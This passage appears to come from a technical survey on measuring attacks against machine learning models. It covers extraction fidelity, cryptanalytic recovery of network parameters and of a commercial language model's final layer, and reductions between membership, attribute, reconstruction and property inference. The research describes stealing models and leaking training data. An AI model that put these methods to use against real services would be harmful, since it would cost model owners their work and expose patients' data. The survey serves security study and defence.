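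### A judge who samples

Suppose a copy of the hospital's model has 95% fidelity on ordinary patients. As with two threshold models, the judge's advantage from n random queries is the chance that the original and the copy differ on at least one of them. That chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at n = 59.

| Fidelity | Random queries for a 95% chance of catching the copy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
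| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A copy that fails this test can still be useful. A clinic that runs the 95% copy on one patient has a 95% chance of getting the answer the original would give.

The result also depends heavily on which kind of inputs the judge uses. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing-picture classifier on the same set of its answers, changing only the random choices in training. The copies agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to cause errors, and 60.2% of pictures made of random noise. A judge would need 44 queries with ordinary pictures to have a 95% chance of telling two such copies apart, but only six with noise.

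Even when the researchers fixed every random choice, agreement on ordinary pictures rose only to 93.7%, because graphics processors don't always carry out the same calculation in the same way. The researchers conclude that an attacker who trains a copy can't get much above 93.4%. That limit applies to the clothing pictures, though, and in the same paper a trained copy of a house-number classifier reached 97.6% after 4,000 queries. The copies agreed most easily on typical examples of each category, so the limit probably depends on how many atypical examples a dataset contains.

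A model can also reach high fidelity without querying the original. In their largest experiment, the original was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had it label 1.3 million public pictures and trained a copy on the answers. By a lenient measure based on the top five guesses, the copy's fidelity was 96.2%. But a model of the same design, trained on the public labels without any queries to the original, scored 95.1%. The queries closed only 23% of the remaining gap to perfect fidelity. Salem and colleagues' correction for a membership attacker's baseline makes sense here too, so a fidelity grade should come with the fidelity that the attacker could have reached without the original.

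### A judge who chooses

A judge who compares the copy with the original on random inputs can miss a difference between them. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero on all but a tiny share of inputs. That share can be as low as 1 in pᵏ, where p is the number of values each input feature can take and the network's width grows in proportion to k. With 256 shades per pixel and k = 10, it is about 1 in 10²⁴. A copy that always outputs zero would have almost perfect fidelity on random inputs, even though it is wrong wherever the network's output is not zero. An attacker may need about pᵏ queries to find such an input, while a judge who already knows one can reveal the difference with a single query.

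Deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent, meaning that they agree on every input, is NP-hard. Even a judge who has both sets of parameters may therefore miss an input on which they differ, and for large networks equivalence is usually impossible to verify.

It is also too strict for models that return scores, since computers round their results. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) propose an approximate form. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if, for x drawn at random from S,

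Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The copy's scores differ from the original's by at most ε on all but a share δ of inputs. This ε and δ are unrelated to those in differential privacy. If the models return labels and ε is 0, the fidelity is 1 − δ. If δ is 0, ε bounds the error on every input in the set.

A small ε doesn't guarantee that the judge's advantage is small. Suppose a copy's scores are always off by 0.00000003. A judge who sees every digit detects this from a single answer. If the interface rounds scores to four decimals, the two models give different answers only when a score falls right next to a rounding boundary. This happens on about 0.03% of inputs if the scores are evenly spread, so a sampling judge needs about 10,000 queries. A grade in terms of ε and δ should therefore include the number of digits the judge sees.

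To measure ε for δ = 10⁻⁹, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compare the two models on a billion random inputs and take the largest difference. That is slightly too few inputs, because by the 3/n rule for trials without a false alarm, they support only a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence.

### Why queries can't reveal the exact parameters

The last judge reads the parameters, and no attacker who sees only answers can reliably satisfy this judge. The reason is easiest to see in a network of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on 0 otherwise. The hospital might use a network with two of them:

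score = −3 + 2 × max(0, 0.1 × age − 5) + 0.5 × max(0, 0.05 × blood pressure − 6)

Swapping the two units changes the order of the parameters in the file, but the sum stays the same. The owner could also multiply everything going into the first unit by 10 and divide what comes out by 10, which turns its term into

0.2 × max(0, age − 50)

Both versions give a 70-year-old 4 points and a 40-year-old 0. Any positive factor c works, because max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z). Adding a unit that always outputs 0 also leaves the scores unchanged.

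All these versions look the same to an attacker. If a layer has 32 units and every order is equally likely, the chance of guessing the right order is 1 in 32 factorial, or about 1 in 2.6 × 10³⁵. More queries or a faster computer wouldn't improve that chance, so the judge who reads the parameters would almost certainly reject even a functionally equivalent copy.

An attacker who can observe more might do better. Jagielski and colleagues mention an earlier attack that monitored the processor running a network and recovered its weights with an average error of 0.0025. Rounding could also help the attacker, because large models often store each weight in only four or eight bits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues note that most of the equivalent versions could not be stored exactly at such low precision. Finding the one that can is hard in general, though perhaps not in every case.

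A more useful test first removes differences that don't affect the outputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov match each unit of the copy with one in the original, rescale it, and then compare the parameters. From the remaining differences they can calculate an upper limit on the error for all inputs at once, which sampling cannot provide. The matching sometimes failed even when the networks agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on practically every input tested. The researchers suspect that the parameters can be changed in other ways without changing the outputs, so this test may also reject a good copy.

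### From regression models to small networks

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models they had trained on two commercial services. They extracted two logistic regression models from Amazon, with 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees from BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. When a service returns precise probabilities, d + 1 queries are enough to extract a logistic regression with d inputs, however much data it was trained on. The hospital's three-parameter model has d = 2.

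Two judges graded the copy, one on sampled test records and the other on inputs sampled evenly from all possible inputs. They gave different grades to a copy of a neural network with 2,225 parameters, trained on census records.

| Queries | Agreement on test records | Agreement on evenly sampled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
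| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

A judge would need 163 queries using test records, or 52 using evenly sampled inputs, for a 95% chance of success against the first copy. The apparent reversal in the last row isn't meaningful because it is based on a handful of disagreements among more than 10,000 inputs.

These copies came from solving or fitting equations for all the parameters together. The attack by Jagielski and colleagues instead recovered a ReLU network with one hidden layer piece by piece, using about 12 queries per parameter. For networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test pictures, so we can be 95% confident that their fidelity was above 99.97%. At 100,000 parameters, the copy and the original disagreed on two pictures.

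Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov graded that attack and their own by the largest possible error in the score.

| Attack | Parameters | Queries | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 25,120 | 300,000 | 23 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 25,120 | 600,000 | 0.000000006 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 34 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 100,480 | 3 million | 0.00000004 |
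| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, two hidden layers | 4,020 | 370,000 | 0.0000000000007 |

An attack that almost never gets a test picture wrong can still be off by as much as 34 points on other inputs. A few badly estimated weights can cause this error, and a judge who samples pictures is unlikely to notice it.

The later attack comes close to functional equivalence, but its assumptions greatly favor the attacker, who knows the network's design, may submit any numbers as inputs, and receives the score to 64-bit precision. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov say that adding noise or returning only a label would easily defeat it. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends this kind of recovery to units with an adjustable slope for negative inputs.

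### When the model returns only a label

An attacker who sees only labels learns less about the network than one who sees scores. Besides reordering and rescaling, the owner can double all the final scores, or add the same amount to each, without changing the top label. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) therefore requires a copy whose scores are right up to a constant factor. Its attack needs a number of queries proportional to 2ⁿ for a network with n hidden units, and 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10¹⁹ for 64 units.

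In 2025 Carlini and others published a polynomial-time extraction method. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) objects that some units are on for almost every input. The attacker learns about a unit by seeing it switch on or off, which can take exponentially longer in deeper networks. Leaving out even one of these nearly always-on units causes a noticeable error in the copy. The paper proposes recovering the missing parameters from their effects on later layers.

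In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) use a remedy of this kind. They report the first complete extraction of trained networks with several hidden layers from labels alone. The networks classified small images and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, so the smaller ones had 64 hidden units in total. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs.

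A fidelity of 98% gives a sampling judge a 95% chance of success after 149 queries. This test also used random numbers from a normal distribution as inputs. As with the clothing classifier, agreement on noise can differ a lot from agreement on real pictures, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how well the copy would do the original's job.

Extra access doesn't always help an attacker on deep networks. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack access to internal values and even to the original's parameters, but on their largest network it recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer. It recovered between 51 and 57 units in that layer when they were of a type that never switches off completely.

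### One layer of a commercial language model

None of these methods could extract a large language model, but in 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of models that OpenAI was selling access to. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. Those scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, and an attacker can find that number by collecting slightly more than 4,096 full sets of scores. The number is the model's width, and further calculation gives the layer itself.

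| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer | Average error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions | withheld | $200 and $800 | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimates) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right. For comparison, the weights of a layer filled with random numbers would be off by about 0.02.

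The attack recovers the layer only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. For the LLaMA model, that matrix would have about 17 million entries, compared with 131 million in the layer. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover such a layer exactly from the scores.

A single recovered layer can't answer queries on its own, so it has no fidelity to measure. An attacker can still use it to distinguish two models of different widths with an advantage close to 1, but two models that differ only in their earlier layers could yield the same recovered layer. The layer also contains only about 2% of the parameters in a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

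The attack depended on two options that let customers see and adjust token probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them, which made the attack harder or more expensive.

### A complete transformer block

Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why the older attacks didn't work on production language models. The models take text instead of numbers, use units other than ReLU, contain components such as attention and normalisation, return answers of limited precision, and are far larger. Zheng, Chen and Dong overcame three of these obstacles on a small scale in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026). They recovered one complete transformer block, with attention, normalisation and up to 1,049,088 parameters. A transformer, the usual design for language models, consists of many similar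 blocks.

The error was at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the output when the block calculated with 64-bit numbers, and 0.1% or 0.8% with the two 16-bit formats tested. These errors are 2 to 20 times the rounding error of a single number in the same format. A judge who can compare every digit would still tell the copy from the original, but one who has to allow for ordinary rounding differences might find it difficult.

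For the largest blocks, the attack took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, compared with 30 in 2020. Each answer from the block contains 256 numbers, so the attacker receives between 67 and 120 numbers per parameter. Query counts can be used to compare efficiency only between attacks whose answers contain about the same amount of information.

Attention adds its own symmetries, because each of the eight heads in the largest block uses pairs of matrices and only the product of each pair affects the output. This leaves at least 16,000 of the million numbers undetermined, so Zheng and colleagues grade their attack on the products instead. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies, in a simplified setting, which parts of a transformer an attacker can identify at all from its answers.

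The attacker in this experiment feeds chosen numbers directly into one isolated, artificial block. Attacking a commercial service would be harder because a customer can only send text, which passes through a whole stack of blocks. Zheng and colleagues mention another attack, from November 2026, that recovers small models with several layers but requires more outputs and much higher precision.

### How comparable the published grades are

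Most extraction attacks train a substitute on the original model's answers rather than recovering its parameters. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on such attacks against image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another. Few papers stated what their attacker was supposed to know, and some of those ran experiments that didn't match what they had stated.

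Two attacks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers show how much the attacker's data matters. Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 queries to train a substitute that was right 88% of the time, but their attacker had all 50,000 of the original's training pictures, without the labels. The *SoK* review of attacks that use explanations reports an attack by Miura and colleagues that used no real pictures and reached 81% after 2.5 million queries. That attacker even received gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each input. The two attacks copied different classifiers, but most of the ten-thousandfold gap in queries probably comes from the first attacker having the training pictures.

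Gradients help when the rest of the attacker's view stays the same. *SoK* describes another experiment in which a substitute for a handwritten-digit classifier needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. For a linear score like the hospital's, one gradient reveals the weights for both age and blood pressure.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and fidelity together. They also describe a third common measure, transferability, which is the share of inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the original. The judge chooses the inputs, but only ones the copy gets wrong, and accepts any wrong answer from the original. Transferability is therefore easier to achieve than functional equivalence. One network extracted by Jagielski and colleagues had 100% transferability but only 99.3% fidelity.

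### Whether distillation counts

Training a substitute on a model's answers is the same procedure as distillation. Oliynyk and colleagues explain that companies normally use distillation to make a smaller version of their own model, often with access to that model's parameters and training data. A method that needs only the finished model's answers works equally well on someone else's model. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) calls this stealing. It copies two commercial models that turn text into lists of numbers, and estimates that the training outputs cost $88 for one and $68 for the other.

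Distillation counts as extraction on this scale even when the model's owner consents, because consent matters legally but doesn't change what a judge can tell apart. Wang and Luan also count cloning a model's functions as extraction. Distillation usually earns a modest grade. Most students aim for the teacher's task accuracy, some reach high fidelity on ordinary inputs, and the random choices in training keep them from functional equivalence. Because language models vary their answers, the judge has to compare samples of text. The equality test by Gao and colleagues could usually detect when a service had only stored the same weights less precisely, so it would probably distinguish a student from its teacher easily.

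A copy with a low grade can still cause the owner a large loss. A student that any judge could tell from its teacher may take away the teacher's customers. The recovered layer of babbage is almost exact, but Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for it. They leave open whether recovering parameters threatens developers more than distillation does.

Extraction is hardest to grade when the student learned only a little from the teacher, such as when a language model was trained on a few thousand of another model's answers to mathematics problems. The fair comparison is with the same student trained without those answers, as with the public labels in the Instagram experiment. If the answers raise neither the student's accuracy nor its fidelity, there is no extraction to grade, even if the terms of service forbade the training.

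## Ranking attacks against each other by reductions

Attacks with equal advantages can differ in what else they make possible. Reconstructing a patient's file from a model also reveals that the patient was in the training set, but knowing that the patient was in the training set isn't enough to reconstruct the file. One way to rank attacks is therefore by which other attacks they make possible. Inria's plan takes this idea from Herlihy's hierarchy, which ranks the objects that programs use to coordinate.

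### Herlihy's hierarchy

Processes, which are programs running at the same time on one computer, coordinate through shared objects in its memory. The simplest object is a register, which processes can only read and write. A queue lets processes add items at one end and remove them from the other. Herlihy (1991) ranked such objects by how many processes can use them to reach agreement.

In this task, known as consensus, each process proposes a value, such as which version of a patient's file to keep, and all the processes must agree on one of the proposals. Each process must finish in a limited number of its own steps, even if the others are slow or have crashed. An object's consensus number is the largest number of processes that can always reach consensus using objects of that kind and registers.

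| Consensus number | Objects |
|---|---|
| 1 | registers |
| 2 | queues, stacks, test-and-set, swap, fetch-and-add |
| 2n − 2 | an operation that writes to n registers at once |
| no limit | compare-and-swap, queues that let a process look at the front item without removing it |

Two processes can agree on a proposal by using a queue that starts with two items, "winner" and "loser". Each process writes its proposal in a register and then removes an item. The process that gets "winner" keeps its own proposal, and the other reads that proposal and adopts it. With three processes, a process that doesn't get "winner" can't tell which of the other two did.

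No other program for three processes works either, and the proof uses indistinguishability. If such a program existed, there would be a moment when the outcome depended on whether process P or process Q moved next. Suppose that both are about to remove an item from the same queue. Once both have moved, the queue is in the same state whichever went first. If P and Q then crash, the third process has the same view in both cases and must make the same decision, although the outcome was supposed to depend on the order. (Other cases, such as both adding an item, take more work.)

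Compare-and-swap replaces a register's value only if the old value is the one the process expected, and it returns the old value. If the register starts empty, each process can try to replace "empty" with its own proposal. Only the first attempt succeeds, and every later process finds the winning proposal, however many processes there are.

Consensus is a good yardstick because it is universal. Any object that solves it for n processes can, together with registers, build every other object for n processes. Each process keeps its own copy of the object being built, and the processes use consensus to agree on which operation to apply next. A queue can't build compare-and-swap for three processes, because the three could then use the compare-and-swap to reach consensus, which they can't do with a queue.

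### The map of attacks on training data

Salem and colleagues worked out which attacks on training data yield which others. Their map includes the standard membership game and dataset distinguishing, the game in which the attacker picks both training sets. It also includes three further attacks:

- In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and has to name a missing value, such as the patient's blood group. The advantage is the success rate on members minus the success rate on non-members, so general medical knowledge doesn't count.
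- In reconstruction, the attacker knows every training record except one and has to produce the missing one, exactly or within a permitted error.
- In property inference, the attacker has to tell which of two populations the training records came from, such as one where 40% of patients return to hospital and one where 60% do.

A reduction with constant c turns any attribute attack with advantage A into a membership attack with advantage at least c × A, where c is a fixed positive number. It guarantees that if no membership attack on a model has an advantage above p, no attribute attack on that model has an advantage above p/c. This guarantee is useless when c is too small. For example, with c = 0.01, a limit of 0.04 on membership advantage gives a limit of 4 on attribute advantage, which already cannot exceed 1.

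The table shows whether resisting the attack in the left column implies resisting the others. Here m is the number of values the missing attribute can take, and R is the number of possible records.

| Resisting this | Membership | Attribute | Reconstruction | Dataset distinguishing | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | – | yes, c = 1 | no | no | no |
| Attribute | yes, c = 1/m | – | no | no | no |
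| Reconstruction | yes, c = 1/R | yes, c = 1/R | – | no | no |
| Dataset distinguishing | yes, c = 1 | yes, c = 1 | yes, for attacks that succeed more than half the time | – | no |
| Property | no | no | no | no | – |

Each "no" means that someone can construct a case that resists one attack but is highly vulnerable to the other, not that every model behaves that way.

### From attribute inference to membership inference and back

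An attribute attack can be turned into a membership attack with the same advantage. The membership attacker, who has the whole record, hides the blood group, runs the attribute attack on the rest, and answers "in" if the attack's guess is correct. The true-positive rate is then the attribute attack's success rate on members, and the false-positive rate is its success rate on non-members. The difference between these rates is the advantage in both games. If the attribute attack is right for 45% of members and 40% of non-members, both advantages are 0.05.

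In the other direction, an attacker can use a membership attack to infer an attribute with m possible values. The attacker picks one of the values at random, completes the record with it and runs the membership attack. If the attack outputs "in", the attacker answers with that value, and otherwise gives no answer. The random pick is right with probability 1/m, so both success rates are the membership attack's rates divided by m. With eight blood groups, a membership advantage of 0.3 becomes an attribute advantage of about 0.04.

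This can happen without the attacker learning anything about the missing value. Suppose a membership attack labels every member "in" but does the same for any record that differs from a member's only in blood group. The attribute attacker then names the right blood group for one member in eight, no better than a blind guess, and gives no answer for people who don't resemble any member. Its advantage is 0.125, entirely because it gives no answer for non-members.

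Zhao and colleagues state that attribute inference requires the ability to tell members from close non-members. The silent attacker, which never queries the model, is an exception because it has an advantage without that ability. Their proof relies on an assumption about attackers of this kind. Experiments still supported their conclusion. Attribute attacks built from three membership attacks had almost no advantage against classifiers, even highly overfitted ones. The attacks did better when a value close to the true one counted as a success.

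### Why resisting membership inference isn't enough

The hospital's count of returning patients shows that resisting membership inference doesn't imply resisting dataset distinguishing. Suppose there are n patients, and each patient's bit is a fair coin flip.

1. In the membership game, the data contain either the target or a replacement. Half the time the two have the same bit, and there is nothing to detect.
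2. Otherwise, the count is K in one world and K + 1 in the other, where K is the number of ones among the other n − 1 patients. The best possible advantage is the total variation distance between K and K + 1.
3. To get this distance, the attacker adds up P(K = k) − P(K = k − 1) over every k where the difference is positive. The probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall, so the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is the height of the peak. For large n that is about 0.8/√n.
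4. Halving this, because of step 1, gives a membership advantage of about 0.4/√n. That is 0.04 for 100 patients and 0.004 for 10,000.
5. In dataset distinguishing, the two counts always differ by one, so the advantage is 1 for every n.

A reduction would need a fixed positive c such that some membership attack always had an advantage of at least c. But for any positive c, every membership attack's advantage falls below c if the hospital has enough patients. For c = 0.01, about 1,600 patients are enough. Salem and colleagues give the same argument with a slightly looser limit of 1/√n.

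The exact count also shows that resisting membership inference doesn't imply resisting reconstruction, since anyone who knows the other records can find the missing bit by subtraction. Reconstruction can succeed where membership inference fails because the reconstruction attacker knows far more, even though producing a record sounds harder than recognising one. If the membership attacker also knows the other records and has two candidates for the last one, a reconstruction that is right 80% of the time gives an advantage of at least 0.6, as long as the candidates are far enough apart.

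Property inference is separate from all the other attacks. With 100 patients, an attacker who sees the exact count can tell a return rate of 40% from one of 60% with an advantage of about 0.96, while the membership advantage stays near 0.04. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1 limits the advantage in dataset distinguishing to 0.39 but lowers the property advantage only to about 0.95. Differential privacy hides each patient's contribution to the count, but a property of the whole population hardly depends on any one patient. Salem and colleagues cite a real example by Ateniese and colleagues, in which a differentially private classifier of network traffic still revealed whether its training data included traffic from Google's website.

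A model can also reveal membership without revealing a property of the training data. Suppose two hospitals have identical populations, and the property is which of them supplied the data. If the "model" is a list of the patients' files without the hospital's name, anyone can check whether a patient's file is in it, but nobody can tell which hospital the files came from.

The remaining separation is between reconstruction and dataset distinguishing. A model might expose two extremely unusual records and hide all others. A reconstruction attacker with a randomly chosen target would almost never be assigned either one, but a distinguishing attacker, who picks the datasets, would choose those two records.

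A successful reconstruction attack does yield a dataset distinguisher. The attacker draws two random records as candidates, runs the reconstruction and names the candidate closer to the result. Suppose the reconstruction comes within η of the truth with probability γ, and a second random record is more than 2η away from the first with probability at least α. The advantage is then at least

2α(γ − ½)

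or 0.54 when γ is 0.8 and α is 0.9. At γ = ½ or below, the formula guarantees nothing.

### From membership tests to whole training records

Salem and colleagues' reduction from membership inference to reconstruction loses nearly all of the advantage. The attacker tests a single record chosen at random from all possible records, so with a million possible records, an advantage of 0.3 shrinks to 0.0000003. In Levi and Dagan's theorem, the attacker tests a list of candidates and keeps much more of the advantage, but the theorem requires strong conditions.

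The attacker designs a family of data distributions, and chance selects one of them. The attacker learns which one and draws a list of n²/δ candidates from it. The n training records are then random draws from that list. The membership test has to meet these conditions:

- On average it flags at least a share q of the training records.
- It flags any given candidate outside the training set with a probability of at most about δ²/n².
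- Both rates hold when the training records come from the list, except with probability δ over the choice of list.
- δ is much smaller than q.

With probability 1 minus a small multiple of δ, every candidate the test flags is then a real training record. The expected number of records is roughly proportional to q × n.

For example, take n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a test that finds 20% of members:

1. The list has 1,000² / 0.01 = 100 million candidates.
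2. The chance that any candidate appears twice in the training set is about 0.5%.
3. The false-positive rate has to be about 0.01² / 1,000², or 10⁻¹⁰. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm is then at most 100 million × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1%.
4. The test flags 200 training records on average. The problems in steps 2 and 3 have a combined probability of at most about 1.5%, and they can cost the attacker at most 1,000 records. On average the attacker therefore still recovers at least 185 different records.

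If the test found only 1% of members, step 4 would subtract 15 from 10 and guarantee nothing, so δ has to be much smaller than q.

Ordinary membership attacks have false-positive rates far above the required one. At a rate of 10⁻³, the test would flag about 100,000 non-members. LiRA found 8.4% of members at that rate on CIFAR-10, and the same performance here would flag 84 members along with the 100,000 non-members. An experiment could not easily confirm a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ either, since that would take about 30 billion trials without a false alarm. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem therefore has to prove the rate mathematically.

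Levi and Dagan do this for one class of problems, in which the learner minimises a convex, or bowl-shaped, measure of error. They prove that for every learner that is accurate on all distributions, some distribution lets an attacker efficiently recover a constant fraction of the training records. The result requires the number of features per record to grow as n⁸, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training records. For 1,000 records, n⁸ is 10²⁴.

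The attacker also chooses a different distribution for each learner. Levi and Dagan prove that this is unavoidable when the learner has over 100,000 times as much training data as their result allows. Such a learner could avoid leaking its training data on any one known distribution by returning a fixed answer whenever the data looked like that distribution and training normally otherwise. It would remain accurate, and the fixed answer would reveal almost nothing about individual records. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a particular hospital's model leaks its training data.

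Levi and Dagan show that, in the convex case, a polynomial number of samples can replace the attacker's exact knowledge of the distribution.

### Where extraction fits

Salem and colleagues leave model extraction out of their map because a stolen model doesn't directly reveal training data. They treat successful extraction as moving the attacker from black-box to white-box access, which is accurate only if the attacker recovers the exact parameters.

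An attacker with any copy of a model can query it for free, without limit, and without the owner seeing. If the copy is functionally equivalent to the original, any membership attack that uses only the model's answers works equally well on the copy. The attack can fail if the copy only has high fidelity. Suppose the hospital's model answers 1 for its 1,000 training patients and 0 for the other 999,000 people in the region. A single query to the original reveals whether someone was in the training set. A copy that always answers 0 has a fidelity of 99.9% but reveals nothing about membership.

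Even a functionally equivalent copy can lack information that the original's parameters contain. Suppose the hospital returns only "high risk" or "low risk", and a programming error doubles all three parameters whenever one particular patient's record is in the training set. Someone who can read the parameters and knows their normal values has a membership advantage of 1. Doubling the parameters changes none of the answers, so someone who sees only the answers has an advantage of 0, however many queries they make.

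In general, neither extraction nor membership inference yields the other. If the hospital ignored its patients' records and took its three parameters from a textbook, three queries would extract the model, but no membership attack could beat chance. Conversely, a service could truthfully report whether a record was in its training set and answer all other queries with a pseudorandom function. Membership inference would then be trivial, but an attacker with limited computing power couldn't copy the rest of the model.

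An attacker who reconstructs the entire training set may be able to extract the model by repeating the training. They would need to know the training algorithm and its random choices, and the result could still differ from the original, as it did with Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifiers.

### Combining attacks

An attack that doesn't yield another by itself can still make the other more effective. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for predicting when this happens. Under their rule, an attack on a finished model can help another if it supplies something the other needs and lacks. They list four such things: data that overlap with the training set, knowledge of the population, a copy that behaves like the target, and knowledge of the target's design.

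Attackers can also reuse each other's query results. Someone looking for an input that fools a model may make many unsuccessful queries, and another attacker could use the answers to train a copy of the model.

Poisoning, which tampers with the training data, works differently. It can help a later membership attack by making a model treat members and non-members more differently. Duddu and colleagues used their rule to explain results from 40 earlier papers, and then tested five combinations that they hadn't found in the literature. These are some of the results on image datasets:

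| Earlier attack | Later attack | Measure | Later attack alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Property inference (45% or 55% of one sex) | accuracy | 70% | 98–99% |
| Extraction | Property inference (47.5% or 52.5% of one sex) | accuracy | 55% | 97–99% |
| Reconstruction | Property inference (50% or 90% of one sex) | accuracy | 63% | 88% |
| Reconstruction | Attribute inference | AUC | 0.69 | 0.74 |
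| Reconstruction | Membership inference | true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Poisoning | Extraction | fidelity | 67% | 40% |

In the top row, extraction raises the advantage from 0.40 to at least 0.96. The property attack trains on models with each of the two proportions, but it is unclear how copies of a single target could provide examples of both. The gain might be smaller against a target whose proportion the attacker doesn't know.

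The reconstructed pictures had a small effect on membership inference. When they made up half of the attacker's data, the attack found about 35 of the 1,000 members in the test instead of 15. When they made up three-quarters, it found only about 21, perhaps because errors in the pictures added up. The reconstruction also required white-box access.

Poisoning made extraction harder, as in the backdoor case that Wang and Luan cite. The poisoned model's accuracy also fell from 62% to 34%, so the attacker was copying a less useful model.

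These results are weaker than reductions, which hold for every model that meets their conditions. Duddu and colleagues describe their rule as heuristic and offer no theoretical guarantees. Whether combining attacks helps also depends on what the attacker running the later attack already has. For example, white-box access makes extraction unnecessary, and an attacker who has all the training data gains nothing from reconstruction.

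Some combined attacks can be split into simpler ones. In a game by Humphries and colleagues, the training set comes from one hospital and the non-members from another, and the attacker doesn't know which hospital supplied the training set. Salem and colleagues prove that the advantage in this game is at most the highest membership advantage within one hospital plus the highest property advantage between two hospitals. If the hospitals publish counts for 100 patients and have return rates of 40% and 60%, these two terms are about 0.04 and 0.96. A high score in the combined game would then mainly indicate property inference.

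Low-ranked attacks can be harmful in combination, which is a problem for any ranking modelled on Herlihy's. Theorists call a hierarchy of objects robust if no combination of low-ranked objects can do what a higher-ranked one does. Attacks don't form a robust hierarchy. Against the function built from two secret numbers, two attackers who each have an advantage of 0 can reach an advantage of about 0.99 by pooling their answers.

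### A ladder or a partial order

Four of the five attacks that Salem and colleagues map can be ranked by difficulty for the attacker. Dataset distinguishing is the easiest, reconstruction is next, and membership and attribute inference are tied for hardest. This order depends on what each attacker knows. Reconstruction ranks as easier than membership inference only because the reconstruction attacker already has every other record. Levi and Dagan's attacker has a list of candidates but knows none of the training records, which makes reconstruction the harder task. Reconstructing a record also settles whether it was a member, whereas an ordinary membership test can be right about many individual records and still fail on a list of 100 million.

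Property inference isn't part of this ranking, and extraction can't be ranked above or below membership inference, so the attacks form only a partial order. The comparisons are also less exact than those in Herlihy's hierarchy of synchronization objects. A queue built from compare-and-swap works fully, but a reduction between attacks can lose most of the advantage, and the losses multiply when an attacker chains several reductions.

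Dataset distinguishing can be used to grade defences against attacks on individual records, because resisting it gives at least some protection against membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. It is a poor way to grade attacks, because an attacker who sees an exact count can distinguish the datasets every time and still have a membership advantage of only 0.04.

Recovering a model's exact parameters is universal in a limited sense, because anyone who has them can compute whatever a black-box attacker could learn from queries, apart from clues such as response times. With enough computing power, their best attack of any kind is therefore at least as good as the best black-box attack. But queries alone can't reliably reveal the exact parameters, and this way of ranking attacks has no levels like those Herlihy's hierarchy defines by number of processes.

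For attacks on models, the closest analogue of a consensus number is the smallest distance g at which an attack strongly distinguishes a known, finite class. The argument from pairwise comparisons shows that, at a high enough level, such an attack yields a copy that is wrong on less than a share g of inputs. The attacker can use this copy to audit the model. If two groups each make up half of the inputs, the copy gives the difference between their approval rates to within 2g. An attack with a smaller g can do everything that one with a larger g can, provided the class, the inputs and the level are the same and the attacker has enough computing power.

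This yardstick doesn't cover membership inference. For the model that answers 1 only for its training patients, adding one patient changes one answer in a million. An attack that strongly distinguishes models at g = 0.01 could easily miss that change. Nobody appears to have found a single task that ranks attacks on both models and training data the way consensus ranks shared objects. Salem and colleagues doubt that there is one best game even for attacks on training data, because small differences in what the attacker knows can change the result so much.

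## Where a grade misleads or cannot be obtained

An accurate grade can still support a wrong conclusion, and for some models nobody can measure a grade. A careful reader can spot most of these problems, and most have at least a partial remedy.

### Different training sets, one model

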